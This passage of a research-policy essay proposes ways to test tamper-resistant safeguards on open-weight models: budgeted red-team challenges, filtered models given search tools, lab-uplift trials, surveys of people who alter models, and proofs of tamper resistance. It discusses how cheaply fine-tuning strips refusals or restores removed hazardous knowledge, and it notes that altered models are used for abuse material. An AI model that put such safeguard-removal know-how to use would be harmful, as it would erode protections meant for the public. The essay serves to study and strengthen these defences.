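Outside teams have broken many defences, but they rarely report all the resources they used. In a better test, organisers would publish a model with and without its defence and give every team the same resources, for example $10,000 of computing, six weeks and a shared library of documents. Teams would have to report failed runs, hours worked and any help from AI agents. A second track could require teams to find their own documents, which would show how much protection comes from having to search for data.

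Teams should be free to use any method, including the cheaper ones in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* that leave the weights unchanged. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, some unlearning methods that look successful on standard measures may only redistribute the knowledge instead of removing it. Judges should therefore ask about the subject in several forms, not only the one the defender trained against.

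A defence would deserve a larger grant if, say, twenty teams attacked it and even the cheapest successful attack used most of the budget, while breaking the same model without the defence cost $50. If several teams succeed for less than $100, the funder should stop funding that defence. If every type of defence fails this way in two or three successive rounds, with new entries each time, the funder would have good reason to stop funding tamper resistance altogether. A round in which nobody succeeds is harder to interpret, because the prize may have been too small to attract skilled attackers.

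The challenge should use a harmless stand-in subject such as medicine. Maiwald and colleagues reasonably chose not to release their model weights, the withheld data or their fine-tuning code, because their results could help attackers, so outsiders can't simply rerun the attack. A medical challenge would avoid this problem, though it might understate how hard it is to find data on a subject with less published text.

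*TamperBench* is the closest thing to a standard test. Its code is public, and other researchers can add attacks and defences to it. So far the team has used it to test refusals, although it could also test models that lack hazardous knowledge. Its main results measure harmfulness, so an estimate of what an attack costs would have to come from another source.

OpenAI ran a large public contest with a $500,000 prize pool for people who found "novel" vulnerabilities in its two open gpt-oss models (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). A contest that rewards novelty produces a list of weaknesses, but it gives nobody a reason to find the cheapest way to exploit a known one, which is what a funder needs to know.

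A challenge to break tamper-resistant models should come before the other experiments because it can start with existing models. If someone can break a defence for $50, researchers don't need to test it in a scaling study or a trial with volunteers.

### An ignorant model with a search engine

Researchers could measure how much search tools would help an attacker with a filtered model by comparing a model that knows the subject with one that doesn't, each with and without search tools. The tasks should take a person days, such as working out from twenty papers why an experiment keeps failing. Including a group of people using only an ordinary search engine would show what the models add.

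Suppose, for illustration, that the unfiltered model with search tools completes 60 per cent of the tasks and the people complete 20 per cent. If the filtered model with search tools completes 55 per cent, filtering protects mainly against people who use the model offline, and funders should stop relying on filtering for models that can browse. If the filtered model completes only 25 per cent, an attacker gains little from it, and filtering is worth extending to larger models.

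Such a comparison needs pairs of models that differ only in the knowledge they contain. Roland and colleagues can make these pairs from a single training run, which produced an 800-million-parameter model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training five separate filtered models for the same combinations would have taken five times as much compute. With a module deleted, the model resisted fine-tuning on that subject about as well as a filtered one. But they tested attacks with only about half a million tokens at every model size, and they expect a larger attack to recover some of the ability.

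The evidence is mixed on whether filtered models can use information supplied while they run. Filtered models could use the right text when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt, but the models didn't have to find it. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical tokens repeated medical terms from the question but almost always used them wrongly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and a larger one would probably make better use of the text it is given. For protein models, Maiwald and colleagues suspect that filtering may be less effective when a model looks up related sequences as it runs, but they did not test this.

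### From test scores to practical help

A controlled trial could check whether a model that has regained its WMDP-bio score is also a useful assistant for laboratory work. Researchers would randomly assign people without laboratory training to four groups, all with internet access. One group would have only the internet. The other three would also have the defended model as released, the same model after an attack had restored its test score, or the undefended version. Everyone would attempt harmless tasks, such as growing ordinary cells, that require hands-on skills similar to those used in dangerous biological work. The assessors would not know who had used which model.

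If the attacked model helps people as much as its undefended twin does, the published costs of recovering a test score are fair estimates of the cost of recovering real help, and a cheaply broken defence is as weak as the scores suggest. If it helps much less, the defence is stronger than the scores suggest and deserves more work. The trial might also find that even the undefended twin helps people no more than the internet alone. In that case, models of that ability would have little to protect, and a funder could wait for stronger ones.

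The main obstacle is the size of the trial. If 20 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone and 30 per cent succeed with a model, a trial needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With four groups, that is nearly 1,200 people in supervised laboratories. If the model raised success to 50 per cent, about 40 people in each group would be enough. A small trial that finds no effect can therefore rule out only a large effect.

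No team that has attacked tamper-resistant models has reported a trial like this. Model tests suggest that it would be worth running, because different measures don't always agree. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 with the filter on biological content switched off. The model outscored every human expert on knowledge tests. It also did well on agentic tasks, but SecureBio found those results less conclusive.

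Tests of harmfulness also agree only moderately with one another. *TamperBench* compared increases in its chosen score with increases in three other tests and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. If written tests differ this much, none of them is a safe guide to what a person could do in a laboratory.

### Who alters open models

The case for partial protection assumes that many misusers would have to remove a safeguard themselves. Suppose instead that 10,000 people misuse a model, but only 100 of them removed the safeguard and the rest downloaded an altered copy. A safeguard that stops 90 of the 100 leaves ten people who can still supply everyone else. If 9,000 of the 10,000 had altered their own copy, the same safeguard would matter much more, at least until the people it stopped started downloading altered copies.

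Existing counts of altered files don't show how many people use them or what those people can do. Casper and colleagues attribute this gap to the lack of central control, and note that open models often pass through several rounds of modification in different countries. The same paper reports that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, but that finding doesn't show how many offenders altered a model themselves.

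Sites that host models could publish totals, such as how many separate accounts download altered models and how many of those also upload them. Researchers could then survey the people who publish altered models about their training, tools and reasons, and the hours and money they spent. People planning an attack won't answer honestly, so the survey would mostly describe hobbyists. Police case files and records of abusive accounts banned by developers of closed models could fill some of the gap, if police and developers agreed to share them without names.

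The researchers should count models with refusals removed separately from models with restored knowledge. If nearly everyone who misuses models with refusals removed uses copies that someone else altered, funders should stop paying for tamper-resistant refusals as a barrier to misuse and spend the money on tracing and removing altered models. Work on safeguards that remove knowledge could continue if almost nobody publishes models with that knowledge restored. If many misusers alter models themselves, using ready-made tools they barely understand, that would favour work on both kinds of safeguard.

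### A proof for or against

A theorem could settle part of the dispute without an experiment. Rosati and colleagues' February result covers defences that slow training by raising curvature, but a sceptic would want a theorem that covers every defence that leaves the model useful. The theorem would need that condition because a developer could make a model perfectly tamper-resistant by publishing random numbers in place of trained weights. It could show, for instance, that anyone can teach dangerous biology to any model that is good at ordinary biology, for a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch. If someone proved this and the fraction was small enough, funders should stop supporting safeguards in freely editable weights, though work on secure hardware and encryption could continue.

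Supporters of tamper resistance would need a defence with a proven minimum amount of training needed to undo it. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues also require the proof to specify whether this minimum holds for every model the method produces, for the average one, or with a stated probability. A minimum that holds for every model has to cover the one that learns fastest, but it could still be useful because even that model might learn slowly.

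*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) comes closer to this than most work on unlearning. Its method pushes forgotten material below the point at which the model would reproduce it, and its theorem limits how far an attacker with a given budget can raise it again. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, the score for recovered text stayed at or below 0.33 even when the attack budget grew a hundredfold, while models without the method approached full recovery. But the paper describes the theoretical limit as conservative and relies on the measurements for its main claim. The limit also depends on properties of the model's error surface that an attacker may be able to change by rewriting the weights. Outsiders would need to test the method against rewriting before treating it as a step towards a guarantee.

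### What evidence can't settle

Even complete answers to these questions would leave some disagreements unresolved. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that removing a safeguard from a new model costs $5,000. They also agree that, over the next two years, an unprotected release would lead to ten serious incidents, a protected release to eight, and keeping the weights closed to five. But if the weights stayed closed, 2,000 laboratories, hospitals and small companies would lose the use of the model.

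Ana would publish the model with the safeguard, because she doesn't think preventing three more incidents justifies taking the model away from 2,000 organisations. Ben would keep it closed, because he thinks it does. A third researcher might consider two incidents too small a gain to justify any work on the safeguard, and put the money into DNA screening. None of them is wrong about the facts, and a more exact cost figure would not make them agree.

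Real researchers differ in a similar way. In the 2025 talk, Casper said that current defences fail after dozens of steps of fine-tuning, yet he had come to think that open-weight models were the most important place to apply safeguards research. The argument from falling costs uses a far more favourable figure, 10,000 steps, but its conclusion about priorities is more pessimistic. Part of the disagreement is about whether researchers will find better methods, which will become clear with time. Another part is about whether a weak defence against a serious danger is a reason to work harder on it or to work on something else.

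Delay raises a similar question of value. Surveys and trials might show that a safeguard postpones one kind of attack by a year, but they can't show how much capability ordinary users should give up for that year, or whether a small cut in the chance of a catastrophe should count for more than a modest but certain benefit today. The benefits of openness are just as hard to value. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model allowed independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. The people who gain from such research are rarely the people a misused model would harm, so comparing total benefits and harms doesn't settle what is fair.

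While the evidence is missing, what people do depends on where they place the burden of proof. The companies behind the July 2026 letter wanted protections tied to demonstrated harms, while Amodei wanted tests before release. If a model's dangers are uncertain, someone who takes the first view will publish it and someone who takes the second will hold it back, even if both have read the same inconclusive study. Funders of defences face the same choice. One may keep supporting a method until outsiders break it, and another may wait until outsiders have tried and failed. Both can agree in advance on the test and the threshold, but they still have to choose what to do until the result arrives.
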